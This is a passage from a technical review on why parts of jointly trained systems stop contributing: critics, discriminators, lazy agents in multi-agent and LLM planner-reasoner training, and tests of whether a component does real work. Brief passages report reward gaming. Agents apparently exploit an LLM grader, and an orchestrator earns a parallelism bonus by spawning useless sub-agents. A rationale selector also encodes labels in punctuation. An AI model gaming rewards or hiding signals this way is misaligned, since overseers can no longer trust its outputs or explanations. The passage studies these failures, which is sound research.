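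The two sets of results are partly compatible. Mysore and colleagues looked for the smallest actor that was good enough, whereas Mastikhina and colleagues measured any decline in performance relative to a full-sized actor. An actor can be good enough and still do worse than a full-sized one, as the running task shows. Mastikhina and colleagues also found that the same small actors did better with better data or less pessimistic critics, which supports the idea that a small network can often represent a good policy.

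But the size of the decline remains unexplained. Both teams tested SAC, so its pessimism can't explain the whole difference. They used different tasks, and Mysore and colleagues shrank the critic before they shrank the actor, which may have limited overfitting. Neither team varied these conditions in a way that would show whether they explain the difference.

### Small critics for language models

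Language-model training has produced the opposite arrangement, a large actor with a small critic or none. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic. It has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, attribute the move away from critics to the computation they require and to their poor estimates when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer. They found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could guide an actor with 8 billion, but less well than a full-size critic. A second small critic added little at first, because both critics had started from the same pretrained model and gave nearly identical estimates. It helped more once they trained the two on different answers.

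Liang and colleagues gave the critic more information instead. While it scores one answer, their critic also sees other attempts at the same question, labelled correct or incorrect. If all the others failed, it sees the true answer too. The actor sees none of this. The extra information doesn't depend on the actor's next word, so by the proof above it doesn't bias the average update. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

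| Training method | Critic | Actor with 4 billion parameters | Actor with 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| PPO | Same size as actor | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| With labelled attempts | Same size as actor | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| With labelled attempts | 0.6 or 1.7 billion | 47.8% | 49.9% |

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in reward a critic predicts. It is zero for a critic that always gives the same estimate. The small critics with labelled attempts scored 0.655 and 0.632, compared with 0.446 and 0.564 for PPO's full-size critics. Without the labels, accuracy with full-size critics fell to 44.1% and 48.8%, so the critic needed the labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

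These results are compatible with Mysore and colleagues' view that critics need more capacity than actors in control tasks. Those critics started from random parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues point out that a language-model critic starts with what it learned in pretraining. Liang and colleagues also found that better information can make up for a smaller network.

### A discriminator that is too accurate

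In a generative adversarial network, the generator plays a role like the actor's and the discriminator one like the critic's. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, treat these networks as actor-critic systems in which the actor cannot affect the reward. The generator turns random noise z into an image x = G(z). The discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image is real. In the original design, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the generator minimises the average of

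log(1 − D(G(z)))

The discriminator usually computes a raw score ℓ and converts it to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). The chain rule then gives the generator's gradient for one image:

−D · ∂ℓ/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

If the discriminator is confident that an image is fake, D is close to zero and so is the gradient. The generator gets the weakest signal from its worst images. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that it minimise −log D instead, which changes the leading factor from D to 1 − D:

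| D for a generated image | Factor with log(1 − D) | Factor with −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

This change doesn't guarantee a useful direction, because the gradient also depends on the slope of the score, ∂ℓ/∂x. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that real and generated images each fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and that these parts barely overlap. A perfect discriminator can then equal 1 around the real images and 0 around the generated ones, with no slope at either. They prove that if a discriminator is within ε of this perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

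M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. To test this, they froze partly trained generators and trained a new discriminator against each. The gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. With −log D it grew instead, but it was noisy and the resulting updates made the images noticeably worse.

*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) replaces the probability with a score that cannot level off in this way, and recommends training the critic as far as possible. The critic can therefore be far ahead without harm, unless its output becomes flat where the other network relies on its gradient.

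### How this differs from being ignored

The stuck actor and the starved generator resemble the ignored code in a collapsed autoencoder, because a factor in the chain rule approaches zero and one network stops learning. But an ignored part sends information to a receiver that doesn't respond, whereas the actor would respond to any slope the critic supplied. The critic is closer to a silent part in its effect on the actor, because it supplies no slope even though its estimates are accurate.

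The shared-error argument doesn't fit either, because a developer can see the failure in the results: the stuck actor still fails, and the generator's images are still easy to recognise as fake. Competition between objectives in a shared network is more like competition between modalities, because one objective shapes features that another needs.

The replacement test also has to change, because the finished system doesn't use the critic's output and swapping it after training has no effect. The test should instead replace the critic during training and compare the resulting actors. Liang and colleagues' comparison comes close to this. They found that GRPO, which replaces the critic with a group average, did slightly better than PPO with a full-size critic. In that setting, the critic did not dominate the actor and seems to have contributed little that a group average could not.

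A critic can even become trivial because training has succeeded. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that when the generator reproduces the data perfectly, the best possible discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

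## Why do agents that share one reward stop contributing?

When several agents learn from one shared reward, the reward shows how well the team did but not whose actions were responsible. Working out each agent's share is the credit assignment problem. An agent can receive the full reward while doing nothing, and it may lower the reward if it tries to help while it is still learning.

### When helping lowers the reward

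Suppose the first of two agents can already earn 8 points for the team by itself. The second agent can wait, which leaves the 8 points intact, or join in. If it joins in skilfully the team earns 12, but if it makes a mistake it gets in the way and the team earns 4. Let q be the probability that it joins in and p the probability that an attempt is skilful. The average reward is

J = 8 − 4q + 8pq

and its slopes are

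∂J/∂q = 8p − 4

∂J/∂p = 8q

For a beginner with p = 0.1, the first slope is −3.2, so training makes the agent join in less often. As q falls, the second slope shrinks too, and the agent's skill stops improving. The team settles at 8 points although it could have scored 12. Joining in raises the team's expected score only once more than half of the attempts succeed, and the agent can't reach that level without practice.

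If the team had earned nothing while the second agent waited, even clumsy attempts by that agent would have raised the average reward. The outcome therefore depends on which agent learns first, as it does with competing modalities. But a slow encoder stops learning because its gradient shrinks, whereas the second agent here starts with a clear gradient toward doing nothing.

Teammates also add noise to the shared reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that agents struggle to distinguish a teammate's exploration from chance events. If one agent happens to score while another waits, both are rewarded, so training also reinforces the waiting.

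### The lazy agent

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the lazy agent problem. Its example is a two-player soccer team rewarded for goals. Once one player scores better than the other, the weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting. This is a failure when practice would have made the team better, though it would be sensible if the weaker player could not improve.

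They found the problem even when a single learner received both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions. It settled on inefficient policies in which only one agent was active. Their remedy, value decomposition, gives each agent its own estimate of future reward, based on what that agent has observed and done, and trains the sum to predict the team's reward:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

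Here h is an agent's history of observations and a is its action. An agent's history poorly predicts points that its teammate scores out of sight, so training tends to assign those points to the teammate's term. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action that maximizes its own term, because maximizing each term also maximizes the sum.

In a game called Fetch, two agents collected objects from the far side of a maze and brought them back. The team received 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. The terms learned through value decomposition mostly separated the points each agent was about to earn from its partner's. Across seven tasks, agents with value decomposition did much better than independent agents or a single joint learner.

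But in the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, agents with separate weights still became lazy, while agents that shared weights and received a label for their role learned the task perfectly. When agents share weights, one agent's experience also improves the other. But sharing weights caused difficulties in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

A team can succeed even if some of its members don't contribute. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, observed agents that remained lazy while their team learned its task. They estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal relation to the team reward and penalized agents for which they found none. This improved team performance and the agents' individual abilities.

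### What would have happened without the action?

Another remedy compares the reward with what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, build on an older method called difference rewards:

D = reward with the agent's action − reward with a default action instead

If waiting is the default in the two-agent example, a skilful attempt scores 12 − 8 = 4 and a clumsy one scores 4 − 8 = −4. If the first agent has a bad round and the team earns only 2 while the second waits, the second agent scores 2 − 2 = 0, so it is not penalized.

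Calculating D usually requires a simulator to replay the situation, and someone has to choose the default. Foerster and colleagues instead train a critic that sees the whole situation and all the agents' actions. For each agent, they subtract a counterfactual baseline, the average value over the actions that agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay fixed:

A = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) · Q(s, u with this agent's action changed to u′)

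Here u is the list of all the agents' actions and π(u′) is the probability that this agent would choose u′. In battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit with a limited view, the method did significantly better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods.

Neither formula removes the trap in the two-agent example. The amount subtracted reduces noise without changing the average update, like the critic's estimate V(s) in actor-critic learning. A beginner with p = 0.1 receives an average difference reward of 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.2, the same as the slope it had before. This negative value correctly reflects the harm the agent's attempts do, but the agent still needs a reason to practise. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives a similar proof for teams of language models, where the baseline is the reward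 the team gets without the agent.

### A planner and a reasoner

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two-agent system from the opening section, in which a planner guides a reasoner through mathematics problems and decides when to finish. In the version with several exchanges, the agents share all their weights and differ only in their instructions. Sharing weights prevented laziness in Fetch but not in ReMA.

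In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply. The planner then ended the exchange, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. After training with Zhang and colleagues' method, the planner prompted the reasoner to count the letters. The reasoner found both repeats and calculated the correct answer, 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260.

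Attention suppression measures a step's influence by blocking attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step change. A blank step tends to score low because it has almost no content to block. A copy also tends to score low because the model can still read the original. The measure doesn't show whether the influence was good, since a persuasive mistake can change the next step as much as a useful correction.

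During standard training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell toward zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues also tried a corrective prompt, which told the reasoner never to give empty or trivial replies and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner. The table compares the versions on MATH500:

| Version | Correct answers | Influence of the agents |
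|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Both substantial |
| Standard training | 74.4% | Reasoner far below planner |
| Standard training with corrective prompt | 75.6% | Smaller gap, but reasoner still below its untrained level |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% | Both grew during training |

The drop after standard training amounts to three of the 500 problems in MATH500. Wan and colleagues had also reported 75.0% and 74.4% for the same base model, but for a version with only one exchange. The drop is therefore weak evidence that laziness harmed accuracy. The influence measurements are better evidence that the reasoner had stopped contributing.

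The difference is larger when scores are averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems. A single model trained by itself scored 55.1%, the standard two-agent system 52.0% and Zhang and colleagues' version 58.4%. In Wan and colleagues' earlier tests, the two-agent system did better than the single model, scoring 53.1% with one exchange against 50.5%. The two studies used different training problems and numbers of exchanges, so comparing them doesn't settle whether two agents are generally better than one.

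### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training method, a version of GRPO for conversations with several turns. Each run gets an advantage, A, which is positive if it did better than the average attempt at the same question and negative if it did worse. The method then divides by the number of turns, T, so that long conversations don't dominate training. If nothing else differs between the runs, the weight on each turn is

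weight per turn = A / T

Suppose half the attempts at a question succeed, so that A is +1 for success and −1 for failure:

| Result | Two-turn run | Four-turn run |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.50 per turn | +0.25 per turn |
| Failure | −0.50 per turn | −0.25 per turn |

A successful two-turn run therefore reinforces each of its choices twice as strongly as a successful four-turn run with the same reward. In general, if two runs split after the same beginning, the ratio of their updates at that turn is

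short / long = (T of long run / T of short run) / κ

where κ is the size of the long run's update relative to the short one's before the division. The short run has the stronger update unless κ is large enough to make up for the difference in length. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than other runs, so successful runs of this kind received extra reinforcement.

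The argument is less convincing for failed runs. Zhang and colleagues say that the shorter of two failed runs receives a smaller penalty, but by their formula the penalty is larger (bottom row of the table). GRPO's advantages also sum to zero across a group of attempts, so if short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra reinforcement and extra penalties for short runs cancel on average. The division favours shorter runs among those that succeed, but this doesn't by itself explain a general drift toward short conversations.

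### Why removing the division was not enough

Without the division, every turn in both successful runs has a weight of +1. This removes the advantage of a short successful run, but a blank reply still receives as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a reward for influence. Since one run gives only a noisy estimate of a step's influence, they average it over steps from different runs that have nearly the same meaning. They also let the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again when a conversation has gone wrong. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

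Leaving out either change lowered accuracy. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 62.5%, compared with 55.0% when the division was restored and 52.5% when the influence reward was removed but the division was still left out. On OlympiadBench, the corresponding scores were 52.3%, 47.9% and 45.3%. These results support both changes, but accuracy doesn't measure how much each agent contributed. AMC23 is also small, and the drop from restoring the division amounts to only three problems.

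Scoring each turn separately doesn't necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues used another model to grade the turns, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They suspect the agents had learned to exploit the grader.

### A role in the prompt

The two agents' instructions assign them different tasks, but a reward for the final answer is the same whichever agent does the work. In one experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the prompts but rewarded the planner when the reasoner's repeated attempts agreed with each other, whether or not the answer was correct. Both agents remained active but exchanged roles. The planner began writing detailed solutions, often including the final answer, and the reasoner began checking them. One typical checking sentence became 30 times as common as under the ordinary reward.

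In another experiment, the planner could divide a problem, rewrite it, or pass it on without guidance. With 1-billion-parameter models, the planner soon passed every problem on without guidance, probably because longer instructions risked a penalty for incorrect formatting. With 8-billion-parameter models, it adapted its choice to the difficulty of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues' corrective prompt made the reasoner more influential, so prompts can help. But these results show that naming a role in a prompt doesn't make the reward depend on whether the agent performs it. Rewarding visible activity can fail too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes systems in which a coordinating agent earned a bonus for parallel work by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful.

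### Options that lose their purpose

A role built into a system's architecture can disappear as well. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses among options, behaviours meant to last several steps, such as walking to a door. Each option has its own policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained all of these parts to maximize the same reward and found that the options tended to get shorter over time. They had expected this, because single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task.

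Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain how the shortening happens. In the version they studied, training changes an option's probability of stopping in proportion to

value of the best option − value of the current option

The best option's value minus the current option's value is never negative, so training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Bacon and colleagues countered this by subtracting a margin of 0.01 from the difference. If an option is worth 0.005 less than the best one, training then makes it less likely to stop.

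Liu and Jing tested whether the learned stopping rule mattered by replacing it with a constant rule that always stopped after one step. Their agents had to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms, with a penalty for every move. As the number of options rose from one to eight, the average number of steps fell from 962.5 to 117.4 with the learned rule and from 963.2 to 122.5 with the constant one. The learned rule therefore had a nearly trivial role in this test. When the only reward was at the goal, the learned rule helped with two options but hurt performance with eight.

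More options helped because the extra ones acted as backups, rather than as longer behaviours. In about 60% of locations, a typical option had become stuck on an action that no optimal policy would choose. With eight options, the chance that all of them were stuck in the same location was only 4%.

In the opposite failure, one option runs the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to updating only the current best option in a given state, so that option improves while the others remain inactive. This resembles routing collapse in mixture-of-experts models.

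A common remedy for very short options is a penalty for switching, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls a deliberation cost. But if the penalty is larger than any possible gain from switching, the agent has reason to keep the same option throughout. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that the right penalty may differ between environments and calls a general solution an open problem. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes learning a separate penalty for each state-option pair.

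## How can one test whether a component does real work?

Liu and Jing replaced a learned stopping rule with a constant one and showed that the learned rule did almost nothing. Their test shows whether a system uses what a component produces. Researchers also test whether the output holds any information, whether its specific content determines the result, and whether the system would work without the component after retraining. These tests can give different answers, since a system may depend on a component that it could easily have learned to do without.

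### Is information present?

In a variational autoencoder, the simplest check is to measure the KL term for each number in the latent code. If the term is zero for every input, the encoder's distribution for that number always matches the prior, so the number carries no information about the input. But a KL above zero doesn't prove that the number is informative. The free bits method has the same weakness, because it only stops the KL penalty from pushing the term below a set minimum.

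*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) avoids this problem by measuring how much the mean of the encoder's distribution changes between inputs. For each number in the code,

A = variance of μ(x) over the inputs x

The number counts as active if A is above 0.01. In one model of handwritten digits, 19 of the 50 numbers were active. The values of A fell into two widely separated groups, so the exact threshold mattered little. Removing the inactive units from any of the models changed the log-likelihood of test data by less than 0.06 nats. In the linear example with s = 1, A is 0.75, while a number exactly at the threshold would carry only about 0.005 nats. However, A measures only differences in the mean, so it would be zero if an encoder gave cats a narrow distribution and dogs a wide one with the same mean.

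Mutual information, I(X; A), covers such cases but is hard to estimate when a component's output has many dimensions. Researchers often use a probe instead, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the component's output. A useful score is

probe score = accuracy with the component's output − accuracy with a control's output

A control for a probe might be the same component before training, or one from a system that lacks the mechanism under study. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a control matters. It reports supposed traces of hidden reasoning in control models that lacked the mechanism meant to produce them. Even with a good control, a probe shows only that someone could extract the information, not that the component's actual receiver does.

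### Is it used?

Lowe and colleagues distinguish between positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where the messages change what another agent does. Most of the measures they found in earlier work detected only signalling, and the agents in their payoff games showed positive signalling even when no other agent received their messages.

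To measure listening, they intervene on the message:

1. Fix everything else the receiver observes, including the payoff table.
2. Set the message to each possible symbol m in turn and record the probability of each action, π(a|m).
3. Multiply by the probability that the sender would choose that symbol: p(a, m) = p(m) · π(a|m).
4. Compute Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))] for that game, then average over many games.

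The result is one bit if the receiver always copies one of two equally likely symbols, and it should be zero if the message never affects the receiver's action. In the figures that Lowe and colleagues report, however, the no-effect value is the logarithm of the number of symbols. Their average for the smallest games was 1.408, only slightly above the no-effect value of 1.386.

More generally, a test of use replaces a component's output a(x) while the rest of the system stays fixed:

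| Test | Replacement for a(x) |
|---|---|
| Removal | Zero |
| Mean replacement | The average output over many inputs |
| Optimal constant | The constant that gives the lowest average loss |
| Swap | a(x′), the output for another input x′ |

Attention suppression, which Zhang and colleagues used on their planner and reasoner, is a form of removal. After any of these changes, a researcher can measure the drop in accuracy or the change in the predicted probabilities. The shuffling method that Chen and colleagues examine does the latter. It compares the original prediction p with the new one p′ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

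JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ m), where m = (p + p′) / 2

This is zero if the prediction stays the same and at most one bit.

Activation patching tests whether a component's output can restore a result. The researcher runs the system on an input x, then on an input x′ with a different answer, and then on x′ again with the component's output from x inserted. Aswal and colleagues score the recovery as

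recovery = 1 − KL(original ‖ patched) / KL(original ‖ unpatched)

If the divergence from the original prediction is 2 nats without the patch and 0.5 with it, the recovery is 0.75. A negative recovery means the patch made the prediction less like the original.

### Is the specific content used?

Swapping a component's output can change the result even if the system doesn't use the content of that output as its designers intended. In Chu and colleagues' map system, swapping the whole map would change the photograph rebuilt from it, but moving a visible road while preserving the faint hidden signal would probably have little effect. The same kind of edit can separate the effect of a layer of readable concepts from that of an unlabelled side channel beside it.

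A stricter test changes the content so that it implies one particular answer t, predicted in advance:

content score = share of answers equal to t after the change − share before it

Suppose a message tells a receiver to open box 3, and the researcher edits it to say box 5. If the receiver opens box 5 in 10% of trials before the edit and 80% after it, the score is the difference, 0.7. A receiver that was only confused by the edit would open boxes at random and score much lower. Jeripity Venkata ran this kind of test with false documents, counting how often models adopted the specific false answer.

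*Every Ablation Is a Dose* applies the idea to single neurons. The researchers paired true and false statements that differed in one attribute, and identified one or two neurons in each of four language models that strongly affected the verdict. They then replaced these neurons' values with those from the other statement in the pair. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%, so the neurons' values mattered. But the preference would have reversed if these neurons alone determined the verdict, so other parts of the model also contributed.

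### Would the system manage without the component?

The remaining test trains the system again:

need = score when trained with the component − score when trained without it

Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents with scrambled messages rather than removing the communication channel from finished agents. In their smallest games, agents trained with real messages earned an average of 1.43 points, compared with 1.42 for agents trained with scrambled ones. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe two versions of this test for ordinary prediction models. One retrains the model without an input, and the other retrains it with that input's values shuffled, which keeps the model the same size.

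Retraining a system without a component shows whether the component is replaceable, but the original system may still rely on it, since the retrained system can find another solution. Lowe and colleagues note, for instance, that agents without messages may learn a fixed convention that earns the same reward. Training runs also vary by chance, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the component and several without it.

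### When neither component looks necessary

In a hypothetical system, components A and B each read a yes-or-no question. They both send a receiver the question's number and the same answer, which is right 90% of the time. The receiver ignores any message whose number doesn't match the question it has to answer. Half of the correct answers are yes.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 90% |
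| A shuffled between questions | 90% |
| B shuffled between questions | 90% |
| Both shuffled | 50% |

Neither component looks necessary when tested alone, but the system can only guess when it loses both. This result depends on the question numbers, because without them the receiver couldn't identify which message was wrong when the two disagreed. If it then chose at random, shuffling either component would reduce accuracy to 70%.

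Shapley values divide the credit by averaging over the orders in which one could add the components. If V is the accuracy above chance with only the listed components intact, then

credit for A = ½ [V(A) − V(neither)] + ½ [V(A and B) − V(B)]

In the example, this is ½ (40 − 0) + ½ (40 − 40) = 20 percentage points, and B also gets 20. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) and *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) apply the same averaging to the units of neural networks.

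The credit is fair in that identical components receive equal shares, but it doesn't show how the components work together. The table compares three systems, with accuracy in points above chance. In the third, A and B each send a random-looking bit, and the answer depends on whether the bits match.

| System | Only A intact | Only B intact | Both intact | Credit for each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
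| Same answer, with question numbers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | −40 |
| Same answer, no question numbers | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Two bits that must be compared | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | +40 |

The interaction is V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither). It distinguishes two components that can replace each other from two that must work together, although Shapley values give both pairs the same credit. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly proves that two identical models each get a credit of ½, even though either could replace the other. The score for every combination is therefore worth reporting along with the Shapley values.

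The number of combinations to remove grows quickly, from seven for three components to more than a million for 20. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tests all seven for each of eight groups of three features in a biological model. It uses "redundancy" to mean that removing features together has less effect than the sum of removing them separately. When two components back each other up, the opposite happens, and removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each separately.

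### Replacements that mislead

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the system needed, while spoofing adds false information, which makes the system treat the input as a different one or puts the system in a state it never encountered in training. In the version of the example without question numbers, the 20-point loss from shuffling A is entirely due to spoofing, because B still supplies everything A did.

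Their remedy is to use the optimal constant, the one that does the least damage on average. They prove that no other replacement independent of the input can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't beat the best constant in it. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and one gives something to the other. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a swap. Most of the apparent importance in the standard tests therefore came from misleading replacements. But a constant can also hide real use, as with the smoke detector fixed at "no smoke".

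Swaps are most misleading when components' outputs normally vary together, as they often will when the components process the same input. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, about whom it has learned nothing. In their simulations, five inputs had equal effects, but two were strongly correlated. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three in random forests and neural networks, but not in linear models.

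*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffles that stay closer to real data, avoiding cases such as a record that describes a child as retired. In a jointly trained system, a researcher could swap A's outputs only between inputs for which B's outputs are similar. However, this measures only what A adds to B, so the swap changes nothing if both always send the same answer.

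### Backups and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the shuffling example. Three attention heads help GPT-2 small choose the right name in the Mary and John sentences. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing those eight as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

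Their method looks for components that become more important once others are gone:

growth = effect of removing u after removing the main components − effect of removing u alone

When the main heads were removed first, a known backup ranked above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage but didn't expose the backups. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The removal method requires knowing which main components to remove first.

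*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the idea that such components are dormant. The researchers gradually varied a neuron's signal from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement and measured how later components responded. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, which pushed against the signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal also weakened their opposition, so they appeared to step in and help. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that the researchers could test this way were also counterweights.

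Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at intermediate ones, which is fairly good evidence that the response is gradual. Other smooth curves could also fit, and the pattern broke down for changes beyond the opposite statement's value. On either account, removing one component can understate its importance. The gradual test also helps explain why zero, mean and swap replacements disagree, because each changes the signal by a different, usually unmeasured amount.

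### Averages that hide important cases

A component that is essential for 2% of inputs may reduce accuracy by no more than two percentage points when removed. Accuracy can even stay constant while many answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, therefore measure the flip rate:

flip rate = number of answers that change / number of inputs

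If 5% of the answers become wrong and another 5% become right, the flip rate is 10% although accuracy is unchanged.

Averaging can also hide information. Suppose a number in a latent code has a KL of 0.4 nats for 2% of inputs and zero for the rest. Its average KL is 0.008 nats, which looks negligible. Lucas and colleagues count inputs instead of averaging over them. By their criterion, a number has not collapsed if its KL exceeds 0.01 nats for more than 1% of inputs, so this one has not collapsed.

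Averaging too early causes a similar error in measures of listening. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, computed after pooling all games. Suppose a sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver makes the best reply. The best reply to "left" may be left in half of the games and right in the other half. The message and action look unrelated in the pooled data, although the receiver used the message every time. Lowe and colleagues' measure avoids this by computing the message's influence on the action separately for each game.

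### Components that matter only during training

A test on a finished system can't show what a component contributed during training, so researchers have to test a critic by replacing it while the system is still training. Aswal and colleagues describe what may be another case where a later test misses an earlier contribution. A model had learned a graph problem with the help of hidden reasoning steps, but removing those steps after training lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%.

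### A sequence of tests

A researcher could begin with the cheapest tests and retrain only at the end:

1. Measure the information in the component's output, both on average and for individual inputs, and compare it with a control.
2. Replace the output with the best constant, then with outputs from similar inputs. Record the accuracy, the flip rate and the change in predicted probabilities, and examine the inputs where the effect is largest.
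3. If little changes, disable other components that may hold the same information and repeat the replacements. A large effect now points to a backup, while a small one suggests that the system ignores the component.
4. If the result does change, edit the component's content to imply a particular answer and count how often the system gives that answer.
5. Train the system several times with the component and several times without it.

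## Can an explaining part and a deciding part collude?

Some systems include a component whose purpose is to explain the answer. In selective rationalization, one network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and another, the predictor, labels the text from those words alone. The selected words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews in which people had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. Nobody told the selector which words mattered. Both networks learned from one loss:

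loss = (prediction − rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

The last two terms keep the selection short and favour whole phrases. When the selector picked 14% of the words to explain ratings of appearance, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. With 7% of the words selected, the figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate.

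The design is attractive because the predictor never receives the unselected words, so it cannot use them. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls this guarantee certification of exclusion. Attention weights don't provide it, since a word with a low weight can still have a large effect. But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the selector picks.

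### Full stops and commas

This gap allows degeneration, in which the selection passes on the answer through features that do not justify it. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a selector that works out the label from the full text, then picks a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Nearly every review contains both marks, so a full stop by itself says nothing about the label. The selector's choice of it says everything:

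P(positive | the review contains a full stop) ≈ P(positive)

P(positive | the selector picked a full stop) = 1

If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor does too. The selection is also as short as possible, so a better explanation would not lower the loss.

Replacing the full stop with a comma would reverse the answer, so the component passes a swap test even though its readable content explains nothing, as with the hidden signal in Chu and colleagues' maps. Even Lei and colleagues' precision measure could miss the problem, because it would count a full stop inside a sentence about appearance as a correct selection.

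Codes in real experiments are less clear-cut. In one experiment on appearance, the selector tended to pick colour words. The 2019 paper suggests that it had assigned some colours to positive reviews and others to negative ones, although colour can also be a genuine reason to like a beer's appearance. The evidence is stronger in a second experiment, which gave the selector an extra input, a label predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched people's annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. On a harder set of reviews, the selector left most of the evidence in the words it discarded, which predicted the label with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the selected words.

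### Interlocking

A selection can also be poor when the selector isn't sending a code. In interlocking, the predictor adapts to weak evidence that the selector happened to pick early in training, which makes better evidence look worse. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a review in which sentence A is more informative than sentence B. The table gives the loss that both networks share:

| | Predictor adapted to A | Predictor adapted to B |
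|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

If training starts in the bottom right corner, the loss is 2. It rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor does. Both would have to change together for the loss to fall to 1.

Gradual changes don't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks A. For each of the two predictors, the average loss is a straight line in π, and the better predictor gives

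loss = min(20 − 19π, 2 + 8π)

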